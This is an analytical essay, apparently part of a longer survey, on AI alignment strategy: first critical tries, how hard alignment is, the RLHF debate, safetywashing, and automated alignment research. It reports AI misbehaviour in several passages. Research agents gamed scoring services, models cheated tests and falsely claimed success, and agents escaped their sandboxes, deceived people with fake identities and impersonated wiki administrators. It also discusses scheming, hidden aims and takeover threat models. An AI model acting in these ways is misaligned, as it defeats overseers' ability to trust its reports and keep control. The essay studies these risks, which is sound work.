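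### Practice on smaller failures

Joe Carlsmith's essay *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) separates this claim from weaker ones. A first critical try is one where failure leaves no second chance. Every sip from a new bottle of water is one, since the water could be poisoned, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. The Moon landing worked because engineers had learned enough from less dangerous tests. Success with advanced AI therefore depends on whether engineers can learn enough from tests on weaker AI.

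Carlsmith also asks whether the critical moment, when an AI could defeat humanity if it tried, has to come. People might prevent any single AI from reaching that position by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. But this defence would probably require other AI systems, which might join forces with the attacker. Carlsmith thinks that, if development continues unabated, some group of AIs will probably be able to take over together at some point.

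In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak expects AI to cause failures of growing size long before a fatal one, leaving time to learn from them. Capabilities have grown continuously, and companies deploy each generation of models before they build the next. Barak compares successive AI systems to people given increasing responsibility. One might work as an intern, a later one might manage a team, and another might be the mayor of a town. Barak argues that for all of them to hide bad intentions until one could rule the world, they would have to be perfect at hiding while still making mistakes at everything else.

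A commenter on Barak's essay replied, in support of Yudkowsky's side, that even if failures progress gradually from ones people can learn from to ones that kill them, methods developed on the first kind must still work on the second. Another commenter described a more specific case, in which models above some level of ability can reliably hide their aims but can take over only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study deceptive models only below the first level, but their methods would have to work up to the second.

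*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes that each generation of AI align a slightly stronger successor, so that nobody has to align a system far smarter than themselves. Critics in the comments replied that this assumes the first generation is trustworthy, and that people would struggle to judge whether its alignment work was honest.

Barak's reply seems strong against the worry about a sudden, complete failure with no warning. It is weaker if models become good at hiding problems early on. It also depends on developers stopping to fix the failures they see, because gradual deployment gives people many tries only if they do. Barak admits that developers might explain the failures away instead.

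### How hard the problem might be

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks that most current models are fairly well aligned, but in his November 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* he agrees that the hardest tests are still to come. One is overseeing a system smarter than its overseers. When he wrote, people could still read a record of a model's work and see what it had done. Leike makes the same point in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, describing present work as alignment "on easy mode".

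The other test is whether a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it will go on doing so where nobody can check. At the start of 2024 Hubinger had described three ways in which training might produce a model with bad aims, and had estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic:

- **Learning to predict text.** Hubinger had put this risk at 5–10% and has lowered it to 1–5%, because larger models trained in this way have not developed aims of their own.
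- **Picking up a bad character.** Later training might bring out one of the many characters that a model can imitate. Hubinger put this at 10–15%. It has already happened, but in forms that were easy to detect, since the models often wrote their bad reasoning down.
- **Learning to pursue long-term goals.** Hubinger put this at 20–25% and still worries about it most. A company that trained a model to run a business for profit over months would be rewarding it for gathering money and influence. Developers had done little such training by November 2025.

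A commenter on the essay objected that there was already some evidence on the hard parts, since models had become intelligent without becoming ruthless optimisers. Hubinger's figures are personal judgements, but he has lowered his estimate of one risk because of evidence, while the largest risk remains almost untested. He expects developers will eventually have to "one-shot" alignment, which means trusting a training process whose results they cannot fully check. To prepare, he wants researchers to practise on "model organisms", which are models built with deliberate flaws. So he accepts much of Yudkowsky's description of the task but thinks people can practise for it.

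Hubinger uses a graph by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, to judge how hard alignment is. Its scale runs from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP in between. P versus NP is a question about the limits of computation that was still unsolved after half a century of work when Olah drew the graph. Hubinger thinks alignment could well be as hard as Apollo and is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP.

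*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) tries to put numbers on these labels, using rough estimates from AI models. Making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries. Apollo, with the rocketry that led up to it, took about 3.5 million. Work on P versus NP has taken only 3,000 to 6,000, fewer than the steam engine, so the upper part of Olah's range measures how far progress depends on ideas that more funding cannot produce, rather than the amount of work. The essay puts AI safety research so far at 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with a guess that the job is 10–20% done.

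Each point on the range supports a different policy:

| Difficulty | What a solution would take | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Routine correction of visible faults | Parallel work |
| Steam engine | Long experience of failures and repairs | Parallel work, if people can survive the failures |
| Apollo | A huge effort that governments can plan and pay for | Parallel work on a far larger scale, with a pause if it would finish too late |
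| P versus NP | New ideas that nobody can schedule | A long pause with no known end |
| Impossible | Nothing would be enough | A permanent ban on AI above that level |

OpenAI's proof of a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 suggests that, with AI's help, even a problem as hard as P versus NP may not take decades to solve. But mathematicians can check a proof, and nobody yet has a comparable way to check a solution to alignment.

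In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic accepted the reasoning behind the lower rows. It wrote that nobody should develop very advanced AI if safety turned out to be essentially unsolvable, and that if safety were nearly unsolvable, the right course might be to work on it while "halting AI progress in the meantime". It also warned that the worst cases might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, so developers should assume they may be in a bad case until they have enough evidence that they are not.

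A pause would solve only part of the problem, even in the P versus NP case. *AGI Ruin* treats the deadline and having only one try as separate difficulties, each a grave threat on its own. A pause removes the deadline, but people would still get only one try at the first dangerous system they build afterwards. Researchers would have to use the extra time to develop a theory good enough to predict how a system will behave in conditions where nobody can safely test it.

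## Whether safety research speeds up dangerous capabilities

Some critics want safety research to stop because they believe it brings dangerous AI closer. They point to three ways this could happen. Methods meant to make models safer may also make them more capable or easier to sell. News of safety work may reassure the public and regulators, who then let development continue. And fixing small, visible failures may remove the warnings that would have made people cautious.

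Hardly anyone objects to every kind of safety research. *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) describes a dispute about "prosaic" alignment, which means making today's kind of model behave well with fairly ordinary training methods. Critics say this work speeds companies up, because they cannot release a model until it behaves, and that the methods are unlikely to work on a superintelligence. Defenders say researchers are learning things that may help with superintelligence. At the very least, they say, the methods will let people safely use AI a generation or two more advanced than they otherwise could, and that AI can then help with alignment research.

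### A test for one piece of research

Both sides make claims about two dates. For any dangerous level of capability *L*, *B(L)* is the date when someone first builds AI of that level, and *S(L)* is the date when developers first know how to build it safely. Research helps if it makes *S(L)* earlier by more days than it makes *B(L)* earlier. If a new training method lets developers learn how to build the system safely 30 days sooner, but also lets a company build it 10 days sooner, the net gain for safety is 20 days.

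The same test applies to reassurance and lost warnings, because both do harm by making a delay less likely. If a research result makes governments one percentage point less likely to impose a five-year halt, it brings *B(L)* forward by an average of 1% of five years, or about 18 days. The result is worth having only if it brings *S(L)* forward by more than that.

The same research can pass at one level of capability and fail at another. A method that works on models slightly stronger than today's, but not beyond them, brings *S(L)* forward only for those models, while the money it earns for a company can still make every later level arrive sooner. Critics of prosaic alignment believe roughly this.

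### The case of human feedback

The critics' main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a way to make AI safe. His *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) tells the history and defends the work.

Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015. At the time, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought human judgements were too expensive to train AI on, and he wanted to show they were wrong. He considered starting with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people. A team under Geoffrey Irving then applied the method to language models and finished its first project in 2019. Christiano took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for products, and some of his colleagues began putting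 it into them.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, at the end of November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, and they could not recall a consumer internet application that had grown faster.

Christiano defends the work on RLHF by arguing that harder alignment methods, such as having two models debate while a person judges, use the same technical ingredients, and that researchers could not learn how the simple version fails until somebody built it. He argues that RLHF sped up AI only slightly, because companies could get nearly as far by training models to imitate good answers, and others would have developed RLHF sooner or later. He also argues that avoiding it would have left people underestimating AI for longer, and that AI would then have advanced faster and more abruptly once they noticed. His "wild guess" was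 that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which had been available much longer without causing such excitement. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and the critic compared its effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in capability research. Christiano replied that it mattered more that ChatGPT was easy for anyone to use and built for conversation, and that most people had not noticed how good language models had become.

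Christiano and the critic disagreed less once they compared figures. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%. Christiano guessed that this increase might bring artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) forward by one or two weeks. He put the total effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. The critic thought the extra $10 billion would have three to five times the effect of other AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards general AI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks.

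They also disagreed about whether imitation could have replaced RLHF. In early 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, Sydney, that was hostile to some of its users. Relying on another commenter's guess, the critic thought that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and called the result "economically unviable". If that guess was right, RLHF was what made chatbots good enough to sell. OpenAI's models allowed a cleaner comparison, because the company had trained one version with RLHF and the previous version without it. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests in which the RLHF version was modestly better, though OpenAI may also have trained the two on different data.

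Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because other people would have developed it anyway, or made him responsible for the harm. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or in a different way, can matter a lot even if somebody else would eventually have done it. That seems right, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. If safety researchers got the method two years early, so did the companies that wanted to sell chatbots. The defence that the products would have shipped anyway is therefore only partial, and its strength depends on how much later they would have shipped.

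By these estimates, the work brought dangerous AI forward by a few days to ten weeks. Neither side estimated the benefit in units of time. RLHF passes the test if it made safety ready a few months sooner, which is easy to believe if later methods build on it. Someone who thinks RLHF mainly teaches models to please their raters will put the benefit near zero, and then even a few days is too much acceleration.

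### How much of safety is capability

RLHF makes models both better behaved and more useful, and it is hard to tell which of these a good test score reflects. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether researchers' safety tests were really measuring capability.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined each model's results into a single capability score, using the weighted mix of tests on which the models differed most. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. The correlation can range from 100%, when the order is identical, to –100%, when it is reversed. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The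 researchers counted anything below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on overseeing AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
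| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | –31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | –66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | –87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked the models' capability. A developer could raise its score on one of these by training a larger model, and then present the result as progress on safety. The researchers call this "safetywashing". More capable models did worse on other benchmarks. Their answers more often matched what users wanted to hear, and they answered more questions about dangerous biology correctly.

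The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, shows how a safety measure can turn into a capability measure. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. The Brier score adds the error in the model's stated confidence to *p*(1 – *p*), where *p* is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence, and a lower score is better. A model that is always 50% sure and right half the time has no calibration error and scores 0.25. One that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time also has no calibration error, but it scores 0.09. The second model scores better because it is more accurate, though it is no more honest about its uncertainty. When Ren and colleagues compared language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error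 alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

More capable models get better scores on many safety tests, and this would be true even if nobody worked on safety, so these correlations do not show that safety research makes models more capable. They do matter when researchers choose which safety problems to work on. If a problem goes away as models grow, solving it early gains little, and a researcher who tries to raise the score may end up doing capability research and calling it safety research. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to choose problems that will persist in larger models, and to publish each new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

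Later studies suggest that safety and capability are less closely tied than the worst of these figures imply. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same capability tend to rank models in a similar order, while tests with the same safety label often do not. This may be because "safety" covers several different properties. Because the rankings differ, a developer can choose the safety test on which its model looks best.

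*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) looked at tests of AI agents. Within a single developer's models, the average correlation between capability and safety was close to zero (–0.14 for misaligned behaviour and +0.26 for resisting jailbreaks, on a scale from –1 to 1). Differences in safety between developers remained large after the researchers adjusted for capability. So something other than capability affects how safe a model is, and it seems to depend on what each developer does. But the estimate for misaligned behaviour is uncertain, and the true correlation could be fairly strongly negative.

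*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports that training aimed at safe behaviour made agents much less vulnerable, by more than general growth in capability would predict. An agent's skill at using software tools was also largely separate from its tendency to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Training an agent to ignore such instructions is safety work that does little directly to increase its capabilities. It may still make the agent easier to sell, because a business is more likely to give an agent access to its email if strangers cannot hijack it.

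### Reassurance

Tamlyn Hunt argues in Scientific American that efforts to make AI safe do a different kind of harm if no solution can ever be airtight. All such efforts would then "amount to enabling irresponsible development", he writes, because they let people believe that somebody will solve the problem in time. He lists the main efforts of 2023, including a White House executive order, an international declaration and OpenAI's project on aligning superintelligence. According to the essay's title, safety research is to blame, but Hunt does not ask safety researchers to stop. He asks for a global pause on frontier models while people debate the matter.

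How strong this argument is depends on how likely safety research is to succeed. Yampolskiy guessed that it might raise the chance of controlling AI from 1% to 2%, but Hunt thought one in a trillion to two in a trillion more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that governments halt AI for good, and that people keep control if they do. With Yampolskiy's starting figure, the total chance of keeping control is 10% plus 1% of the remaining 90%, or 10.9%. If safety research doubles the 1% but reassures governments so much that the chance of a halt drops to 9.1%, the total stays about the same. With Hunt's figures, almost any drop in the chance of a halt would outweigh the benefit of the research.

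The conclusion reverses if the odds of controlling AI are better. If research raised the chance of control from 50% to 60%, it would be worth doing even if it eliminated any chance of a halt, because the total would rise from 55% to 60%. Hunt's objection to safety work therefore depends on the claim that control is close to impossible.

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a safety problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers understand it and are unlikely to release a model until it is solved. They may release a model without noticing that "illegible" problems remain. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, so leaders release the model sooner and researchers have less time to work on the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has little value and may do harm, while making an illegible problem legible is almost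 as good as solving it.

Several readers doubted that leaders would wait. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders release models despite problems that everyone can see, solving those problems reduces risk without bringing the release forward. Dai's argument therefore applies only to the extent that leaders are cautious about the problems they know of.

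Dai also considers a reply, based on Christiano's defence of RLHF, that researchers sometimes have to solve a visible problem before they can work on a hidden one. For example, they may need to learn how to align present models before they can align models that people cannot supervise. Dai disputes the details of this dependency and questions how promising the existing approaches to the harder problem are. He also asks whether there are even less visible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

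Safety research can also cause alarm. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) reports that agents created fake human identities and used them to deceive people while the British government's AI Security Institute was testing frontier models. Without these tests, the public might not have learned that the agents would do this. Reassurance is mainly a danger when a company advertises its safety work but doesn't release the unfavourable results, or when it presents capability as safety. Ren and colleagues found Google DeepMind doing the latter with questions from a bias test whose scores had a 76.8% correlation with capability. The test included those questions only as a comparison for the ones that measure bias.

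### Hidden warnings

The critics Halberstadt describes also worry that prosaic alignment makes a "warning shot" less likely. A warning shot is a failure serious enough to frighten people into stopping but mild enough to survive. If researchers train away each small failure as it appears, the first one the public notices may be one that nobody can correct.

Some evidence from 2026 supports the idea that failures lead to caution. Moody counted three major incidents in which agents escaped the closed environments meant to hold them, and researchers responded by calling for slower development. But these agents came from companies that had been doing alignment work for years, so that work had not prevented the failures that served as warnings.

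In one of Moody's cases, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. Some of them posed as one of its administrators. OpenAI apparently knew about this for many months before the public did. If companies had been required to report such incidents, the people who might have acted on the warning would have received it much earlier, and nobody would have had to leave a model less safe.

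Christiano rejects the hidden-warning argument as applied to RLHF. He accepts that RLHF can teach a model to do things that only look fine, but he argues that researchers can still train models without it when they want to study the raw problem. If safety researchers had refused to develop RLHF, he argues, companies that ran into badly behaved models would have developed it later or patched the models in cruder ways. He thinks it is far too optimistic to expect superficial problems to force people to find deep solutions.

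Abandoning safety work in the hope of a warning is a gamble that succeeds only if several things go right. The failure has to be large enough to change minds but small enough for people to recover from. Governments have to respond by restricting development, which they did not do after Grok's outburst. Researchers then have to catch up on the work they skipped. If any of these goes wrong, people face the same dangerous systems with less knowledge. The gamble makes most sense to people who think the skipped work was worthless, but they would have reason to oppose that work even without the hope of a warning.

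People who want to slow AI down need not make this bet, since they can campaign for restraint while others work on alignment. The practical question is how to divide money and effort between the two. Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated this in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, exchanging statements in private and revising them in response to each other. Each convinced the other on many points, and their positions ended up much closer than they had started.

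### Interpretability, testing and automated research

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal numbers to work out what is happening inside it. If they succeeded, developers could check whether a model behaves well for the right reasons, which would bring *S(L)* forward even for very capable systems. The same knowledge might help engineers design better models. This effect is hard to estimate, and Ren and colleagues left interpretability out of their study because it had no well-established benchmarks.

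Interpretability is most likely to pass the test when developers use it to inspect models and keep it out of training. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* imagined a probe that uses a model's internal activity to detect whether the model is being truthful. If a company rewards the model for satisfying the probe, the model may learn to do so without becoming more truthful, which would make the probe's readings less reliable.

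Testing may barely change *S(L)*, but it can delay *B(L)* if a company or government sees the result and decides to wait. A result that nobody acts on may do harm by reassuring people.

Developers can also end up using safety tests as targets for improving capabilities. Researchers built GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, to help study how people can supervise AI that knows more than they do. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 77.7% between GPQA scores and general capability, and by 2026 *Safety, or Just Capability?* was using GPQA as a measure of capability. A developer that trains models to answer such questions is using a safety test for capability research. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests carry less of this risk, because a model can score higher on them without becoming more capable.

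Researchers who build examples of dangerous behaviour to study face a similar problem. One of Christiano's critics argued that a realistic example of an agent turning on its overseers has to get its abilities the same way a future dangerous system would. If so, building one could directly advance capabilities. The risk is smaller if researchers add the dangerous behaviour to an existing model, because the model already has its abilities.

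Automated safety research has the most obvious spillover. An AI system that can form hypotheses, write code and run experiments on alignment can do much the same for capabilities, and a company that builds one for alignment research will be tempted to use it for capabilities too.

Suppose that, without automation, the safety work needed for a dangerous level of AI would take six years and building a system at that level would take four. If automation doubles the speed of both, the safety work takes three years and the system takes two. Automation passes the test, since it brings the safety work forward by three years and the system by only two. But the safety work is still finished a year after the system, because speeding both up by the same factor never changes which one arrives first.

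For safety to be ready first in this example, automation would have to speed up safety research more than one and a half times as much as capability research. A laboratory could try to do this by reserving the automated researchers for safety work. It would also need to keep its rivals from copying the system and using it to build stronger models.

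## Whether safety research needs more capable models

The main argument for letting capability research continue is that safety researchers need the models it produces. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose a race to advanced AI, give two reasons this might be true. Stronger models are more useful to study, and they can do some of the research themselves. If safety knowledge grows mainly in these two ways, a halt would slow safety research about as much as it slows capabilities, and premise 3 of the argument for a halt would fail.

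### Models as objects of study

To learn how a model deceives its overseers, researchers need a model that can deceive them. Amodei compared studying the models of 2023 to experimenting on bacteria, because those models could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He calls the newest models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and researchers can now study, for example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

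Amodei's remaining objections to a pause are not about a lack of models to study, so someone who wants a halt can accept this whole argument and still call for one today.

But the argument from 2023 can be repeated for each new generation of models. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models tend to write down what they intend or take obviously deceptive actions. A method that works on such models may fail on one that hides its aims well. In 2028, someone could argue that the models of 2026 were also too primitive for findings about them to apply to stronger ones. This reasoning has to stop somewhere. Stronger models are useful for research up to the point where the only way to study a model that can escape its overseers is to build one, which makes the experiment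 itself dangerous.

How fast developers reach each level of capability also matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race leaves less time to learn from each generation of models. Suppose researchers need a year to learn what they can from a new model. If its successor arrives after six months, they are only halfway through, and whatever they learn in the next six months comes too late to make the successor safe when it is built. The need for models to study is therefore a reason to build each generation, but also a reason to wait before building the next.

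Some useful work needs no new models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention keeping dangerous people away from powerful systems and reaching an agreement between the United States and China. Legislation and diplomacy take time, and better AI can speed them up only a little.

### The plan to automate safety research

The second reason, that AI can do the research, has become the more important one. In 2022, Jan Leike proposed that researchers first aim for a "minimum viable product" for alignment. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* defines this as AI that safely does all the mental work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

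Carlsmith argues that building an AI that can do alignment research is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence could do the same research. So if people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also build the AI researcher first and finish the work with its much faster help. They might also be able to build the AI researcher even if they could never align a superintelligence alone. Carlsmith adds that everyone already imagines capability research going this way, with people automating the work step by step and AI doing the last part.

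Carlsmith also expects any AI that could cause a loss of control to be able to do alignment research as well as top experts, partly because a rogue AI would eventually have to align its own successors. If that is right, somebody will have a model good enough to help with alignment research before people lose control. But they may have little time to use it, and it may be unwilling to help.

Bowkis and colleagues describe how the plan would run over several generations of AI agents. People first confirm that one generation is not "scheming", or pursuing a hidden aim. These agents then help design and test the next generation. If the evidence is good enough, the new agents join the work and help assess their successors, while people hand over more and more of the research. The hope is that each step is small enough for the current agents to manage.

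OpenAI's 2023 alignment plan relied on a human-level automated alignment researcher, and the company committed 20% of its computing power to the team responsible. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it broke the commitment. An automated researcher can speed up safety work only if the company gives it computing power.

### Weak models teaching strong ones

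Anthropic has tested parts of the plan. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a problem that resembles people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A weak model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The agents had to find a training method that makes the stronger model outperform the weak one. The score is 0 if the stronger model does no better than the weak one, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

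Two of the human researchers spent seven days adjusting four known methods on a task about which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

The agents' methods did not always work on other tasks and models. Wen and colleagues tried two on mathematics and computer code. The best method worked on both, but the other failed on code. They also tried one of the stronger methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, and found no gain beyond random variation. They suspect they applied it badly, but also observe that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they work with.

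The agents cheated as well. They could submit answers to a scoring service as often as they liked, so they worked out the correct answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. On the coding task, they were supposed to learn from the weak teacher which programs were correct, but they ran the programs instead. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they changed the set-up to stop them, the agents found new ways to cheat.

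### Ten failures and 28 researchers

In August 2026 a larger study followed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten common faults in small open models. For each fault the work went as follows:

1. Four agents searched the published literature and wrote a shared survey of earlier methods.
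2. Five research agents, working in parallel, read the survey and one another's results. Each proposed a method and described it in a short paper before trying it.
3. Another AI checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying the behaviour of a stronger model or training on test questions.
4. The agent trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program measured the result, the agent posted it for the others, and the agent started again.

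This went on for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score each method closed:

gap closed = (new score – original score) / (1 – original score)

For example, a model that improves from 0.40 to 0.85 on a test closes 0.45 of a possible 0.60, or 75% of the gap. Each fault had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results using a geometric mean. This mean is zero if the model fails to improve on even one test, so an agent could not succeed by improving on a single test.

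The researchers then tried the selected methods on larger models, sometimes from a different developer:

| Fault | What the model does | Gap closed | Size of the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% | 2 times |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in its material | 79% | 2 times |
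| Jailbreaks | Gives harmful help when tricked | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape its answer | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 57% | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | Does harm for needless advantage | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 2 times |
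| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2 times |

For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to the larger models. The improvement mostly persisted when an AI auditor invented new situations and talked with the model over several turns. The models under study had only about two to seven billion parameters (the numbers set in training), and some dated from 2024. The researchers in this study therefore needed a frontier model much more for doing the research than as a subject of it.

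For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the faults. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. An agent cost about $4 an hour in AI use, while each person earned $150 an hour.

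The comparison favored the agents, because they could try again after every result, while the people submitted their ideas without seeing a score. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. On deception, according to a summary by Anthropic, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while proposals from six human researchers closed an average of 20%. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, so at least one person had come up with a good method in a day without testing it.

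Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when they start from a human idea. They gave one of the 30 ideas to each of 30 new runs and compared these with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, however, nine agents that each received a different starting direction improved faster and finished higher than nine that received none. The agents without a starting direction soon converged on a few approaches. Chen and colleagues' agents ran on a newer model and started with a survey of the literature, and either difference could explain why they needed less guidance.

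The agents still relied on people's work. Both groups read the same human research, and people had chosen the faults and the tests. The agents were very good at improving known methods but seldom departed from them. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed used one published technique.

The winning methods probably also traded some usefulness for safety. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but their check could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The ability to follow precise instructions fell under all ten winning methods, and for five of the faults it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance.

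Another trial came closer to the plan's central step, in which a weaker AI aligns a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, while the released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

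This is encouraging, but the two models were close in general capability, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 on an index and Opus 4.8 scoring 158. The early version had already received some training on alignment. Sonnet 5 was also improving the model against the same kind of audit that the researchers used to score it. The experiment covered ten faults, while Anthropic's full training has to deal with far more. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

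The researchers found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the main study. In two thirds of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from cheating. But they warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more focused on getting a high score might tamper with the scoring.

### Work that people cannot easily judge

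All of these experiments had a number that showed whether a method worked. Most of Bowkis and colleagues' examples come from work without such a number. They call a task "crisp" if experts can reliably agree on whether someone has done it correctly, as with a mathematical proof, and "fuzzy" otherwise. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people can tell whether there is a bus in a picture, even though nobody can define exactly what a bus looks like. The dangerous tasks are both fuzzy and hard to supervise, because human judgement about them is systematically wrong.

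One such task is deciding what a test result means for a future model. Developers cannot safely test whether a powerful model would do serious harm by giving it the chance. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how well it applies to the model they care about.

Another is adding up the evidence from different studies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing a scheming model. If their errors are independent, the model will pass all ten about once in a thousand times. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, in which case every study misses the model, then it will pass all ten about 10% of the time. That is a hundred times as often, even though each study looks the same on its own.

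People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes made by AI agents to be harder to find. Training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might include the word "scheming" in the name of a file that contains a test for scheming, which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots, and they can produce more research than people have time to read.

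As a result, a company could release a dangerous model, fully confident that it was safe, even if none of its AI researchers had tried to deceive it. This is worse than failing to find a solution, because a company that knows it has failed can wait. Scientists in other fields usually discover such errors eventually. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and they gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physicists had decades to correct their mistake, but developers who get only one try would not have that chance.

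The argument that AI errors are worse than human ones rests on reasoning and examples from current models, not on a direct comparison. For example, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases. People can catch most such errors today by checking the code, but they would have more trouble catching a false claim that a body of research shows a model to be safe.

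Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train agents for tasks that people can't judge well. One is to train them on similar tasks that people can check, and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests so that it becomes good at designing new ones. But people can't confirm that the skill has carried over unless they can judge the new tests. The other way is to break a hard question into smaller ones that people can answer. Some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgement, and existing schemes have no good way to combine the answers when their errors are correlated.

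### Which parts AI could take over first

Carlsmith is more hopeful, because much of alignment research is easier to judge than this. Carlsmith compares three kinds of work. The easiest kind to judge only requires checking whether a number went up. In "normal science", researchers ask whether a hypothesis fits the data or what new results it predicts, and people have a good record of judging such work. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can do little except think about the question, and their record is much weaker.

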